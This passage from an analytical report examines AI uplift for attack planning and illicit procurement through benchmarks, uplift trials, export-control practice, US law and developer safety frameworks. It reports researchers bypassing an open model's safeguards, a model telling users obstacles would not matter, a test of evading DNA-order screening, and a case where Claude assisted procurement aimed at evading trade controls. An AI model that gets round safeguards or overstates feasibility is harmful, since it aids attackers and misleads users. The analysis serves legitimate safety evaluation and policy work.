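Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, tried the benchmark on one unnamed open model. They tried to get past its safeguards to have more answers to grade, and the model refused only about 8.1 percent of prompts. Fifteen experts, some in biology and some in covert operations or biodefence, then graded 942 answers.

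The experts rated the accuracy, completeness and danger of each answer from 0 to 10. They also rated its novelty and how likely a user would be to accept it. The researchers combined the ratings into a risk score. A cautious developer would set the threshold for concern at 6 each for accuracy, completeness and danger, and at 55 for the risk score. The table gives the share of answers that reached those thresholds in five of the nine categories.

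| Category | Accurate | Complete | Dangerous | All three | Combined risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target selection | 83.9% | 46.8% | 24.2% | 12.9% | 19.4% |
| Acquisition | 88.9% | 46.6% | 15.4% | 7.7% | 5.3% |
| Production | 89.9% | 41.8% | 17.9% | 9.7% | 9.1% |
| Delivery and execution | 86.6% | 47.9% | 25.4% | 14.1% | 15.5% |
| OPSEC | 72.4% | 31.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 3.4% |
| All nine categories | 87.7% | 42.3% | 17.8% | 10.0% | 10.1% |

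Most answers were accurate, but fewer than half were complete enough to cause concern, and only a tenth were accurate, complete and dangerous. At the less cautious thresholds, that last share was 1 percent. The researchers gave the model an overall grade of B+ or A−, depending on the threshold, and judged the risk relatively low. But they had expected a safe model to refuse most of the prompts, so a developer who looked only at the refusal rate would have judged the risk much higher.

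Target selection, the category closest to operational security knowledge, had the largest share of answers with a high combined score. But judging by the percentages, that category had only about 62 answers. Twelve of them reached the threshold, compared with the six that the overall rate would predict. With nine categories, one could easily stand out by chance, and the researchers saw no drastic differences between them. The OPSEC percentages appear to be based on only 29 answers. The pilot gives no good reason to think that the model was less helpful with the operational parts of an attack than with the science.

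Ackerman and colleagues inferred from these grades that a good answer gave at least some uplift, because they had already excluded prompts that a search engine could easily answer. That is plausible, but the grades don't measure how much better a person would do with the model's help. Average novelty was 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 5, where 1 means an exact repetition of existing knowledge and 2 means slightly novel. Much of the help was therefore probably saved effort, which the pilot did not measure by timing anyone. The percentages also cover only the questions that passed the screening. An attacker would also need answers to many easier questions, where a model would add little.

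Another of the paper's combined measures counts answers that were either dangerous or both accurate and complete. It is 47.6 percent for the whole set but between 76 and 94 percent for every category. Those figures cannot all use the same definition, so the stricter measure in the table is safer to use.

In *BioVeil MATRIX*, a study of AI agents for biology, Provatas, Self and colleagues (2026) criticize the framework for concentrating on tasks. They say it has no explicit scale for how far a model's help escalates and no general account of the stages of misuse. Such gaps could matter for an agent that completes one harmless-looking step after another.

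### Secret answers and redacted results

Graders often cannot look up the correct answer to a question about a guarded building, because it may be secret. The biothreat benchmark has no answer key, so its experts rated how accurate each answer seemed to them. When ratings of the same answer diverged widely, the researchers discarded those far from the median, which barely changed the results. But experts who agree can still be wrong about the place itself. A panel that only read GAO's plans would probably have missed the mistakes GAO's investigators found by visiting.

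Checking a plan for mistakes can itself create risk. An expert who notes every mistake has largely written the corrections, and the marked copy may be more dangerous than the original. Even a list of headings can be sensitive. Ackerman and colleagues published their categories and elements, which they considered too abstract to help anyone, but restricted the ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users because it could serve as a "blueprint". The EPA's collection of chemical-plant data had raised the same problem.

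Tests also go out of date. Ackerman and colleagues asked their experts for tasks that would stay relevant for at least five years. This keeps the benchmark usable for longer, but it favours lasting knowledge over facts that change often, such as guard rotas. They also made a version with place names left blank for each tester to fill in. Two laboratories that choose different cities will run slightly different tests, so their results could differ because of the cities.

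Redaction makes the results hard for outsiders to repeat. Ackerman and colleagues withheld the name of their pilot model because its low refusal rate might attract people who wanted to misuse it. They also mention earlier experiments in which leading models gave large amounts of operational assistance in a biological scenario, but say that non-disclosure and security concerns prevent them from describing the work. As a result, nobody outside the team can assess one of the most direct claims that models help with the operational side of an attack.

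Researchers have found partial solutions. Provatas and colleagues withhold their prompts and the models' answers, and publish only a harmfulness level from 0 to 3 for each broad type of task. *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical safety benchmark, gives each test item a code for its subject, scenario, type of approach and wording. It keeps these codes, each item's result and other harmless data in a cleaned-up record, so other researchers can recalculate the totals and margins of error without reading anything dangerous.

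Anyone can check RAND's result in the same way, using its table of scores to calculate the confidence interval for the twelve teams without seeing the plans. But recalculating only catches errors in the arithmetic. Other experts would have to read the plans to find out whether the original experts scored them sensibly, and someone would have to repeat the experiment with new teams to find out whether the result holds for a newer model.

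## Does help with procurement pose the same risk?

To buy a restricted item, a person usually has to persuade a stranger to sell it. The barrier is the rules and the people who apply them, so it helps to know which goods need a licence, who supplies them, what sellers must ask and what officials do with the answers.

Language models probably know more about procurement than about guard schedules. Governments publish control lists and licensing guidance because exporters have to follow them, and law firms and universities explain the same rules on their websites. Models recall such widely repeated facts best. But a model can only guess how closely a particular supplier reads an order form, because that information, like a guard's rounds, isn't published.

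A weakness in a national rule could help many buyers in many places. But the government can correct the rule for everyone at once, while a museum that changes its rota protects only itself.

Procurement also overlaps with science more than guarding does. A buyer has to know which item would do the job, and an official has to know what the item can do before deciding whether a control applies. In preparing an attack, procurement comes after someone has worked out what to make and before anyone can use it, so knowing every rule doesn't help someone who doesn't know what to order.

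### Why the controls rely on what buyers say

Brockmann and Héau (2025) write in *Use cases for emerging technologies to strengthen export controls on biological items*, a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that export licensing should stop goods from reaching weapons programmes while disturbing legitimate trade as little as possible. For biological and chemical items, 42 states and the European Union agree on common control lists through a forum called the Australia Group, but each state decides on its own licences. An exporter sends the licensing authority documents that describe the item and its declared use and user, sometimes with assurances from the recipient or its government. Officials weigh these against the control lists and any intelligence they have.

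Sellers check whether a customer is under sanctions and whether the order fits the customer's business. Companies that make DNA to order also compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms. This comparison does not depend on what the customer says. But many legitimate laboratories study dangerous organisms, so after a match the company still has to decide whether the customer has a good reason for the order, and the customer supplies much of the evidence.

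The reliance on declarations is hard to avoid because most of the goods have ordinary uses. The same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and its specifications don't show which one the buyer plans to make. Better record-keeping offers only limited help. Brockmann and Héau discuss putting end-user certificates on a shared digital ledger, which would expose later changes to a document, but they accept that it could not stop someone from submitting a false one.

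The volume of trade limits how closely anyone can check each sale. Mulassano (2026) reports European Commission figures for 2024, when EU exporters had 133,470 authorisations and notifications for goods with both civilian and military uses. More than four in five were general authorisations, which let an exporter make many shipments without a new application each time. The system therefore depends heavily on exporters judging their own goods and customers correctly. Authorities blocked 487 transactions because of how the buyer might use the goods, or about one for every 274 authorisations and notifications. The low number could mean that few buyers lie, or that officials catch few of those who do.

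### OpenAI's separate score for acquisition

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) was an early attempt to measure help with acquisition separately. It tested GPT-4, so its results are out of date, but few later studies have described their design in as much detail.

The study's 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. OpenAI gave every participant five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification (producing more of the agent), formulation and release. Experts who did not know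 which participants had used the model scored the answers for accuracy from 1 to 10.

Average accuracy across the five tasks was 0.88 points higher with the model for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students. After correcting for the number of comparisons, OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in either group for acquisition or any other stage. Accuracy was slightly higher with the model on nearly every task, but OpenAI named only magnification and formulation as stages where GPT-4 had brought students up to the level of unaided biologists.

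This is weak evidence that GPT-4 was no help with acquisition. Each comparison had 25 people on either side. By the usual formula, a test of that size needs a real difference of at least 0.7 standard deviations to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average). Correcting for ten comparisons, two groups at five stages, raises that to about one standard deviation, and OpenAI made more than ten. The company acknowledged that it could detect only very large effects. It also pointed out that such corrections guard against false alarms, while missing a real effect may be the worse mistake when a capability is dangerous. The difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if OpenAI had tested only that, with no correction.

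The acquisition score also covered more than purchasing, because participants could gain points for knowing laboratory methods as well as suppliers. GPT-4 had no browsing tool, whereas today's agents would use one to look for sellers. OpenAI found no sign that the model saved time, but each task took only 20 to 30 minutes, and most of the work in a real purchase is waiting, corresponding and filling in forms.

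### Acquisition in later system cards

The strongest published result on acquisition comes from the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the document in which Anthropic reported its tests of the model. One trial found a 2.53-fold improvement, which led Anthropic to activate stricter safeguards. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

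Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher and had substantially fewer critical failures. The models were still far from reliable. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the system card's finding of "substantially increased risk in certain parts of the bioweapons acquisition pathway". It also quotes the card's statement that both new models made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

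"Acquisition" in this trial meant the whole route to having a weapon. Anthropic lists the trial in the card's biological risk results, but a high score could come from better biology, better sourcing or both. The trial is therefore good evidence that the model helped people plan, but much weaker evidence that it helped them buy anything. It also came from the model's developer. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers, it credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial, presumably because OpenAI's study concerned an older model.

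The 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 addresses logistics more directly. Anthropic had specialists in chemical and biological defence develop attack scenarios with an early version of the model that had no safeguards. The specialists called it very strong at "high-level tasks like scenario selection, operational tradecraft, and logistics". The biologists' median rating for uplift was 2 out of 4, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. Each rating covers a whole scenario, so there is no separate rating for logistics.

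Anthropic's science fellows, who were not weapons specialists, did less well with the same model. Reviewers rated their plans marginally feasible, partly because of operational gaps. The model tended to tell users that practical obstacles would not be a problem, and it revised its plans only when challenged. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors. This matters for procurement because a first-time buyer may not know that an order is implausible until a supplier refuses or reports it.

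The card also lists a test of whether the model can get around the screening of DNA orders.

An earlier result points the other way. In the pilot of the biothreat benchmark, the open model's answers about acquisition reached the cautious threshold for combined risk only about half as often as its answers overall. But the pilot tested a different and probably weaker model than Opus 4, and it graded answers to single questions, while the Opus 4 trial graded complete plans.

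### What investigators have seen, and what they expect

The clearest observed case is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers accounts the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. One user, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, was looking for goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The user had Claude search for suppliers and intermediaries, write enquiries in three languages and draft tender documents. Claude also worked with software that operated a web browser to gather prices for about 40 items per tender, a task a clerk would normally do.

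Anthropic says the enquiries concealed who would use the goods, but the same user's briefings to a director, also written with Claude, openly described the aim as getting around European trade controls. The sellers saw only a request for a quotation, while Anthropic could also see the purpose. Anthropic says such activity is still particularly hard to detect because each request seems "individually mundane". The same operation included a contract to build a hospital. A more careful buyer who never wrote the purpose down would look much like any other importer.

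The case shows that someone used a chatbot for illicit procurement, but not how much it helped. Anthropic mostly describes what the user sought to buy, and does not report whether restricted goods reached a military customer. The user was already in the procurement business and might have managed with a clerk and a translator instead of the chatbot. Anthropic also says that it chose its most notable cases, so they don't show how common this is.

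A second case in the same report is more about information than purchases. A user in China had Claude compile public material on a foreign microwave weapon and trace the ownership of companies that might supply its parts. This is another example of aggregation, but the information is about a supply chain rather than a building.

*Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), looks at how states such as North Korea and Iran pay for and obtain what their weapons programmes need. Arnold, who once investigated North Korean sanctions violations for the United Nations, distinguishes "AI-assisted" evasion, in which a model helps with particular tasks, from "AI-enabled" evasion, in which it runs a whole scheme. AI-assisted evasion is already happening, while AI-enabled evasion is mostly a forecast for the next three to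 five years.

Much of Arnold's evidence of current use is about fraud and raising money. North Korean IT workers, for example, have used AI to invent online identities and write job applications, which earns foreign currency but doesn't obtain a controlled machine. The paper is also less consistent about timing than its two categories suggest. In the summary, Arnold writes that proliferators are beginning to use AI to probe screening systems for weaknesses, but in the chapter on the subject he describes what such AI "could feasibly" do, which fits the evidence better.

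Brockmann and Héau likewise warn that buyers could use AI tools to counter the methods that authorities use. They suggest that officials use AI to help test their own export and customs procedures first. The Moscow case, which came to light after both papers, goes beyond those warnings because it involved actual attempts to buy. It still fits Arnold's "AI-assisted" category, since a person chose the goods and directed the work.

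### Does a model lower the barrier?

Arnold makes the best argument that help with procurement poses the same risk. Evasion networks have always needed people to do their paperwork, and people make mistakes. Errors in a ship's registration once led UN investigators to other networks they had not known about. A model that completes documents quickly, consistently and in the right language would remove some of those clues. It would also let a small office handle more transactions than its staff could alone. Officials who check by hand would have more documents to examine and fewer obvious faults in each.

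Falling costs could add to this. Anthropic argued in 2025 that cheaper DNA synthesis, standard reagent kits and widely available laboratory equipment were making materials less of a bottleneck. OpenAI had concluded a year earlier that access to a laboratory and relevant expertise were more likely bottlenecks than information. Both can be right, since ordinary supplies may get easier to buy while controlled ones, and the skill to use them, stay hard to obtain.

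A chatbot cannot give a buyer money, a trading history or somewhere to take delivery. Arnold expects illicit buyers to keep needing intermediaries, and says AI has so far made established methods faster rather than replacing them. Each intermediary may cheat the buyer, keep records or talk to the police. Anthropic concedes that trials based on written plans leave out access to materials and the persistence an attacker would need. No participant in its trial or OpenAI's had to get a real supplier to accept an order.

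Faster correspondence also increases the buyer's risk of being reported, because it lets them approach more suppliers. Suppose each supplier has a 5 percent chance of wrongly accepting a suspicious order and a 5 percent chance of reporting it. These percentages are invented, because no published study gives real ones. A buyer who approaches 20 suppliers then has about a 64 percent chance of at least one acceptance and the same chance of at least one report. The benefit of faster correspondence therefore depends on whether suppliers report suspicious orders and whether anyone connects the reports.

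Someone acting alone without research skills probably gains the most from a model's help with guards and layouts. For procurement, the observed evidence suggests that the main beneficiary is an organisation that already has customers, funds and contacts and wants to process more orders with fewer staff. A model may explain the rules very well to a lone beginner who still can't find anyone willing to sell to them. This conclusion is tentative because organisations place more orders and so leave more evidence for investigators to find.

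### The same answers help people comply

Exporters need much of the same knowledge to obey the law. They have to work out whether an item is on a control list, who the customer really is and which licence applies. Brockmann and Héau report that small and medium-sized firms struggle to tell whether they qualify for a general licence, and often apply for individual ones instead, which adds to the authorities' workload. In universities, scientists often have to classify items themselves.

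Companies already sell AI tools for classifying goods and screening customers. Licensing authorities have moved more slowly, but a South Korean agency uses an AI system to initially classify large numbers of items for nuclear power plants and research reactors. Brockmann and Héau suggest that a language model trained on past applications could check an exporter's classification and flag documents that resemble earlier forgeries. An official would still make the decision. Security rules and legal limits on reusing applicants' data may prevent some authorities from building such a system, and current tools are still weak in research-heavy fields such as biotechnology.

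A developer that made its model refuse questions about export rules would therefore hinder many more honest exporters than illicit buyers, who could read the published rules anyway. Requests for help hiding who will really use the goods are easier to refuse, because an honest exporter has no reason to make them. The hardest requests to judge are technical, such as whether a slightly different model of a machine falls outside a control. An engineer might ask that to comply with the control or to evade it, and the correct answer is the same in both cases.

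## Is it a separate risk from technical knowledge?

Knowledge of guards and floor plans has much less to do with science than knowledge of procurement does, so it is a clearer test of whether operational security knowledge is a separate risk. In a developer's safety framework, a separate risk usually gets its own tests, threshold and safeguards. In practice, developers have to decide whether operational security knowledge needs any of these or whether existing categories already cover it.

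### The case for a separate category

The people who would gain most from operational help may not be the ones who would gain most from scientific help. Zhang collected the descriptions of dangerous users in twelve developers' safety frameworks as of April 2026. For CBRN weapons, Amazon refers to "a non-subject matter expert", Anthropic to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, and Microsoft to several levels of skill up to a doctorate. Some frameworks don't describe these users at all. Scientific education is a sensible way to rank people who might make a biological weapon, but it is a poor guide to who could plan an attack on a school, because a caretaker who knows no chemistry may know every door in the building.

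Zhang's own scale rates attackers on six attributes, each with four or five tiers. Applying it to two invented examples shows the difficulty:

| Attribute | Former employee with a grudge | Team with scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into an existing product | Builds its own tools around a model |
| Prior domain knowledge | None | Works and solves problems independently |
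| Organisational capacity | One person | Groups with leaders and defined roles |
| Operational infrastructure | What anyone can get | Its own purpose-built facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | A day to a week | More than six months |

The former employee is in the lowest tier for five attributes and the second lowest for time, yet may know the building better than anyone on the team. The scale doesn't count that knowledge because Zhang defines prior domain knowledge as expertise in biology, chemistry, radiological or nuclear matters, or cyber attacks. The closest match is an infrastructure tier for people with restricted access, such as current insiders. Zhang designed the scale for CBRN and cyber threats, so local knowledge was outside its scope. But a developer who used it to plan a test of conventional attacks would leave out local knowledge, which is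 one of the most important differences between attackers.

The remedies also differ. A museum that learns its guard rota has leaked can write a new one the same day, but nobody can change how a toxin works. The museum doesn't need an AI company's help to change its rota, and it may never find out that a chatbot was involved.

Many attacks also need hardly any science, which is probably the best reason for a separate category. Removing every dangerous fact about biology and chemistry from a model would make almost no difference to someone planning a shooting. Tests built around unconventional weapons can miss help with operational security entirely. The biothreat benchmark left out many general security questions, and if every specialised test does the same, no test will cover them.

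### How US law divides the information

US law already separates weapon science from protective details. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data that officials have declassified or moved to another category.

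The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information* covers non-public, unclassified security details for nuclear sites and shipments, including security plans, alarm layouts and patrol schedules.

Critical energy infrastructure information extends the idea to power lines, pipelines and similar facilities. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2020 edition) sets four conditions. The information must give specific engineering, vulnerability or design details about how energy is produced or moved, and those details must go beyond a general location. It must also be potentially useful to someone planning an attack and exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act.

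The National Archives' *CUI Category* defines Sensitive Security Information as information from security activities, including research, that officials have determined would harm transport security if disclosed. The definition also covers some private and commercial information.

These rules support the argument about shelf life. Documents containing Restricted Data are never declassified automatically, however old they are. Schedules for shipments of nuclear waste or used reactor fuel stop being Safeguards Information ten days after the last shipment in a series. The designation for energy infrastructure information lasts up to five years unless officials renew it, but even after it lapses, they keep the material private until somebody decides to release it.

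The rules also reflect the fact that operators can correct a security weakness, while there is no equivalent correction for a weapon design. Inspection reports that reveal an uncorrected weakness at a nuclear site are Safeguards Information. Once the operator has corrected the weakness, officials can consider disclosing it, taking into account whether other sites have similar systems.

But the law doesn't cleanly separate science from security. Officials presume that basic physics, chemistry and biology are unclassified. They also presume that Restricted Data, the category best known for weapon science, includes operational details such as where the United States deploys nuclear weapons and how those weapons are vulnerable to sabotage.

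The law is good evidence that officials can define protective information separately and that it needs different handling, but weaker evidence that AI developers need a separate category. These rules mainly protect documents whose holders know what they have. A nuclear operator knows which drawing shows the alarms, whereas a developer with billions of web pages may not know whether any of them does. The categories also cover only certain sectors. For example, a concert hall's alarm plan is not Safeguards Information, even though it is just as sensitive to the concert hall.

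### The case against

The skills that help a model plan an attack also help it plan a school trip, so a developer cannot limit them without making the product worse for everyone. This is a serious objection to removing operational ability from a model, but a less convincing argument against treating the risk as separate, because knowledge of biology is general too, and developers still set thresholds for its misuse.

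Another objection is that existing threat models already include planning. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review of the evidence on AI and biological attacks, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) treated access to information and help with planning as one threat model. They described a chain that runs from a harmful intention, through an idea and biological data, to a living organism that someone has to grow, test and release. Information usually helps early in this chain, but the attacker still needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill. They found no experiments linking better access to information with success at the later stages, and they recommended studying the whole chain.

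Their conclusion that language models did not meaningfully increase the risk is out of date, because it was based on models from 2024 and earlier. Their point about the chain of steps in an attack still holds. If someone plans to use a biological weapon, choosing a place and avoiding the guards are part of the attack, and a separate category for operational security could lead two teams to each assess half of the same plan.

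Peppin and colleagues expected help with planning to matter little because the laboratory work is so hard. That reason doesn't apply to conventional attacks, which need no laboratory work, so planning is a larger share of what the attacker has to get right.

The possible harms also differ in scale. A pandemic could kill millions of people, while the attacker at Tumbler Ridge killed eight. Companies created their frameworks for catastrophes, and adding every serious crime could draw staff and attention away from the worst threats. Prioritizing catastrophes is reasonable, though smaller attacks can do a lot of harm in total if they are much more common.

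The most far-reaching objection is that a broad category could restrict ordinary facts. Fire exits, bus timetables and market opening hours could all help someone plan an attack. The legal definitions are written to avoid this. The energy rule excludes general locations, and the rule on nuclear sites protects drawings and alarm layouts only if they show features the public cannot easily see. The statute behind the nuclear rule, *Safeguards information* in the U.S. Code, also requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to apply the "minimum restrictions needed" to protect health, safety and security.

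A developer who copied those limits would have to decide whether the category includes public facts. A category limited to non-public details would be too narrow to affect ordinary users, but it would contain little that a model knows or can find. Adding public facts would bring in most of what models can supply, along with the wheelchair user's question about the side door. Neither version handles aggregation well. Defining the category by the kind of help, such as assembling a plan to hurt people at a particular place, would avoid some of this difficulty, but the model would then have to judge what the user is trying to do.

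### A simple two-factor model

Some of this disagreement comes from people imagining different attacks. Suppose that an attack succeeds only if both the technical part and the operational part work, and that success in one has no effect on the chance of success in the other. Then:

**Probability of success = technical probability × operational probability**

Now suppose a chatbot raises the operational probability from 0.5 to 0.75. The numbers in this example are invented, and no published study has measured such an increase.

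| Technical probability | Success before | Success after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (very hard science) | 0.5% | 0.75% | 0.25 percentage points |
| 0.3 | 15% | 22.5% | 7.5 percentage points |
| 0.9 (little science) | 45% | 67.5% | 22.5 percentage points |

Success becomes one and a half times as likely in every row, but the increase in percentage points is 90 times as large in the bottom row as in the top one. Better knowledge of the building hardly matters if someone almost certainly cannot make the weapon, but it matters much more if the technical part is easy, because the outcome then depends mostly on the operational part.

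Technical help adds more than operational help when the science is very hard, and less when it is easy. With the operational probability at its original 0.5, doubling the technical probability from 0.01 to 0.02 adds half a percentage point to the chance of success, twice what the operational help added. When the technical probability is already 0.9, raising it to certainty adds only 5 points, less than a quarter of what the operational help added. A developer who restricts only scientific knowledge is therefore limiting the more important factor for biological weapons but the less important one for most conventional attacks.

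This doesn't make conventional attacks the greater danger. If people attempted both kinds equally often and a successful hard attack did 90 times as much damage as an easy one, such as killing 900 people instead of ten, the operational help would add the same expected harm in the top and bottom rows. A pandemic would do far more than 90 times the damage of an easy attack, so the argument about scale is still good for the most extreme cases.

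The two kinds of help also reinforce each other. Zhang cites a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only internet search. Accuracy on these tasks doesn't measure the chance of making a weapon, but suppose, for illustration, that a model raised the technical probability from 0.01 to 0.04 and the operational probability from 0.5 to 0.75. The chance of success, which is the product of the two, would rise from 0.5 to 3 percent, an increase of 2.5 points. The technical help alone would add 1.5 points and the operational help alone 0.25, for a total of 1.75. A developer who tested each kind separately and added the results would miss nearly a third of the increase. Developers therefore have a good reason to score whole plans,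 even if they also score the operational part separately.

### What the model leaves out

Independence is the least realistic assumption. A careful, patient person is likely to do better at both parts. Suppose half of a group has a 90 percent chance of success at each part and the other half has a 10 percent chance. The average chance is 50 percent for each part, and multiplying the averages gives 25 percent. The group's true success rate is 41 percent, because the capable half succeeds at both parts 81 percent of the time and the other half 1 percent. Work on one part can also take time away from the other, as it did for the RAND teams that neglected biology in favour of operations.

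The model says nothing about how many people try or how much harm they do. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, include both in their formula for misuse:

**Expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success**

They calculate this with and without AI, and the difference is the added harm. A chatbot could therefore increase the danger by encouraging more people to try, even if it didn't improve any one plan. It could also reduce the number of attempts by refusing to help or alerting the company. Anterola and colleagues allow for greater harm from a model that anyone can download than from the same model behind a company's interface, because users can copy the downloaded model and remove its safeguards.

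Attackers may also have more than one way to succeed. Anterola and colleagues therefore calculate the chance that at least one route works. If two independent routes would each work half the time, that chance is 1 − (0.5 × 0.5), or 0.75. In theory, a model that found a single extra route could account for the whole operational improvement in the table. In practice, a person who gets caught on one route usually cannot try another.

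Setting a precise threshold requires numbers that better formulas can't supply. Anterola and colleagues describe their figures for cyber attacks as illustrative, and they found the evidence on biological attacks too thin to support a numerical threshold. There is much less evidence on operational planning for conventional attacks, so any precise threshold proposed for it now would be a guess.

### OpenAI's remark about o1

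In December 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model could "help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat", and rated the model's chemical and biological risk as medium. This is one of the few times a developer has used the word "operational" in a risk rating. Reproducing a known threat is mostly laboratory work, so OpenAI probably meant help with organising that work, not with guards or buildings. The rating is therefore probably not an early recognition of operational security knowledge as a risk.

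The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons* reports that OpenAI did not rate the biological risk higher because the experts the models could help already knew a great deal. OpenAI also said that people without expertise could not use the models to create a biological threat. An earlier LessWrong post, *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, had pointed out that the company's finding about experts using o1-preview did not settle whether that model could help a novice. For conventional attacks, novices matter more than experts, because the attacker doesn't need any expertise.

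o1's medium rating had little practical effect on its release, since OpenAI's framework allowed it to deploy models still rated medium or lower with safeguards in place. OpenAI replaced that framework in April 2025. Its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* was the first to use the new version, which tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets thresholds only at "high" and "critical", so the medium rating no longer exists.

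### What the current frameworks cover

Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons already cover operational help. Anthropic's 2025 threshold, for example, covered help with obtaining and deploying these weapons as well as creating them. The case for a separate operational threshold is therefore weak for these attacks, although scoring operational help separately can still be useful.

Outside CBRN, the frameworks cover computers more than buildings. Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds. OpenAI's "high" threshold describes what a model can do, such as automating an entire cyber operation against a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold depends on whether help with cyber attacks would cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic dropped its undecided cyber category from its framework in February 2026 but continued to test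 for cyber abilities.

None of these thresholds covers someone who damages the same equipment by hand. GAO tested whether chatbots would help attack the electrical grid. Such an attack could come under OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's cyber threshold if malicious software caused the blackout, but not if a person with tools caused the same blackout at the same cost.

Google DeepMind's approach would be the easier of the two to extend, because a threshold based on harm could apply to any method. But the company would first have to decide what "severe" means. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found that all of them scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk is acceptable. Most also scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and a company that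 looks mainly for risks it has already listed is unlikely to find others.

State laws have a similar gap. Anterola and colleagues report that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars in damage. A conventional bombing could pass the casualty threshold. But the California law also requires the harm to arise in particular ways, such as expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, a cyberattack or violent crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. Using a chatbot to plan a bombing with conventional explosives would not fit any of these.

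SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This raises the problem of aggregation again. A fire-exit map is plainly public, but it is less clear whether a finished plan is "substantially similar" to twenty web pages that each contain a piece of it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is somewhat broader. It requires companies to assess four named risks (CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation) and to look for other systemic risks, including risks to public safety and security. Operational help with conventional attacks could qualify as one of these. But "systemic" means large-scale effects from the most capable models, and a company could reasonably argue that an attack on one building does not meet that standard. Companies that sign the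 code must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, as Stelling and colleagues explain, so the office could at least ask how a company reached that conclusion.

### Between catastrophe and everyday rules

Companies' usage policies ban harmful uses without setting a minimum number of deaths, so a threat to even one person violates them. OpenAI's 2025 policies ban using its products for terrorism, violence, and developing or procuring weapons, including conventional ones. Anthropic's policies ban helping to disrupt critical infrastructure such as power grids and water treatment plants.

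A catastrophic threshold commits a company to testing a model for a dangerous ability and strengthening safeguards if the model has it. A usage policy lists what customers may not do, and the company enforces it through refusals, monitoring and account bans. The policy does not commit the company to measuring, before release, how much better someone could plan an attack with the model than without it. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own safety framework, but an ordinary usage policy is not part of that framework.

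| Request | Catastrophic thresholds | Usage policies |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the release of a biological weapon | Covered | Banned |
| Plan a large cyber attack on the grid | Covered by OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Banned |
| Plan a physical attack on the grid | Not covered | Banned |
| Plan a conventional attack on a crowd | Not covered | Banned |
| Collect public details about a building, with no stated purpose | Not covered | Usually allowed |

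The clearest gap concerns the third and fourth requests. Everyone agrees that a chatbot should refuse them, but the frameworks do not require anyone to measure how much it would help if it answered. A developer could measure this by adding conventional scenarios to its existing uplift tests and scoring operational planning separately, without treating floor plans as seriously as biological weapons.

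The last request is harder to judge because it breaks no rule, and a builder, a journalist or a disabled visitor might make it for good reasons. A test could measure how completely the model compiles the information, but the developer would still have to decide how much to withhold from people who have done nothing wrong.

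## Can it be filtered out of training data?

In pretraining data filtering, a developer removes selected text before first training a model. The aim is to keep the model from learning certain information, such as the details of a building, so that the developer does not have to decide how much of it to withhold on each request. Researchers have tested filtering on biology, weapons science, medicine and a few other subjects, and it can work well there. None of these experiments tried to remove operational security knowledge, and no other published experiment appears to have tried.

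### How a filter works

Suppose a developer wants a model that knows nothing about chess. The developer first decides which documents count as chess. A manual of openings clearly does, but a novel in which two characters play a game may not. People, or an existing model, then label a few thousand sample documents as chess or not chess, and the developer trains a classifier on the labels. The classifier scores every document in the training data, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold removes more chess but also more unrelated text, such as articles about draughts or medieval bishops.

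The filter's recall is the share of chess documents it catches, and its precision is the share of removed documents that were about chess.

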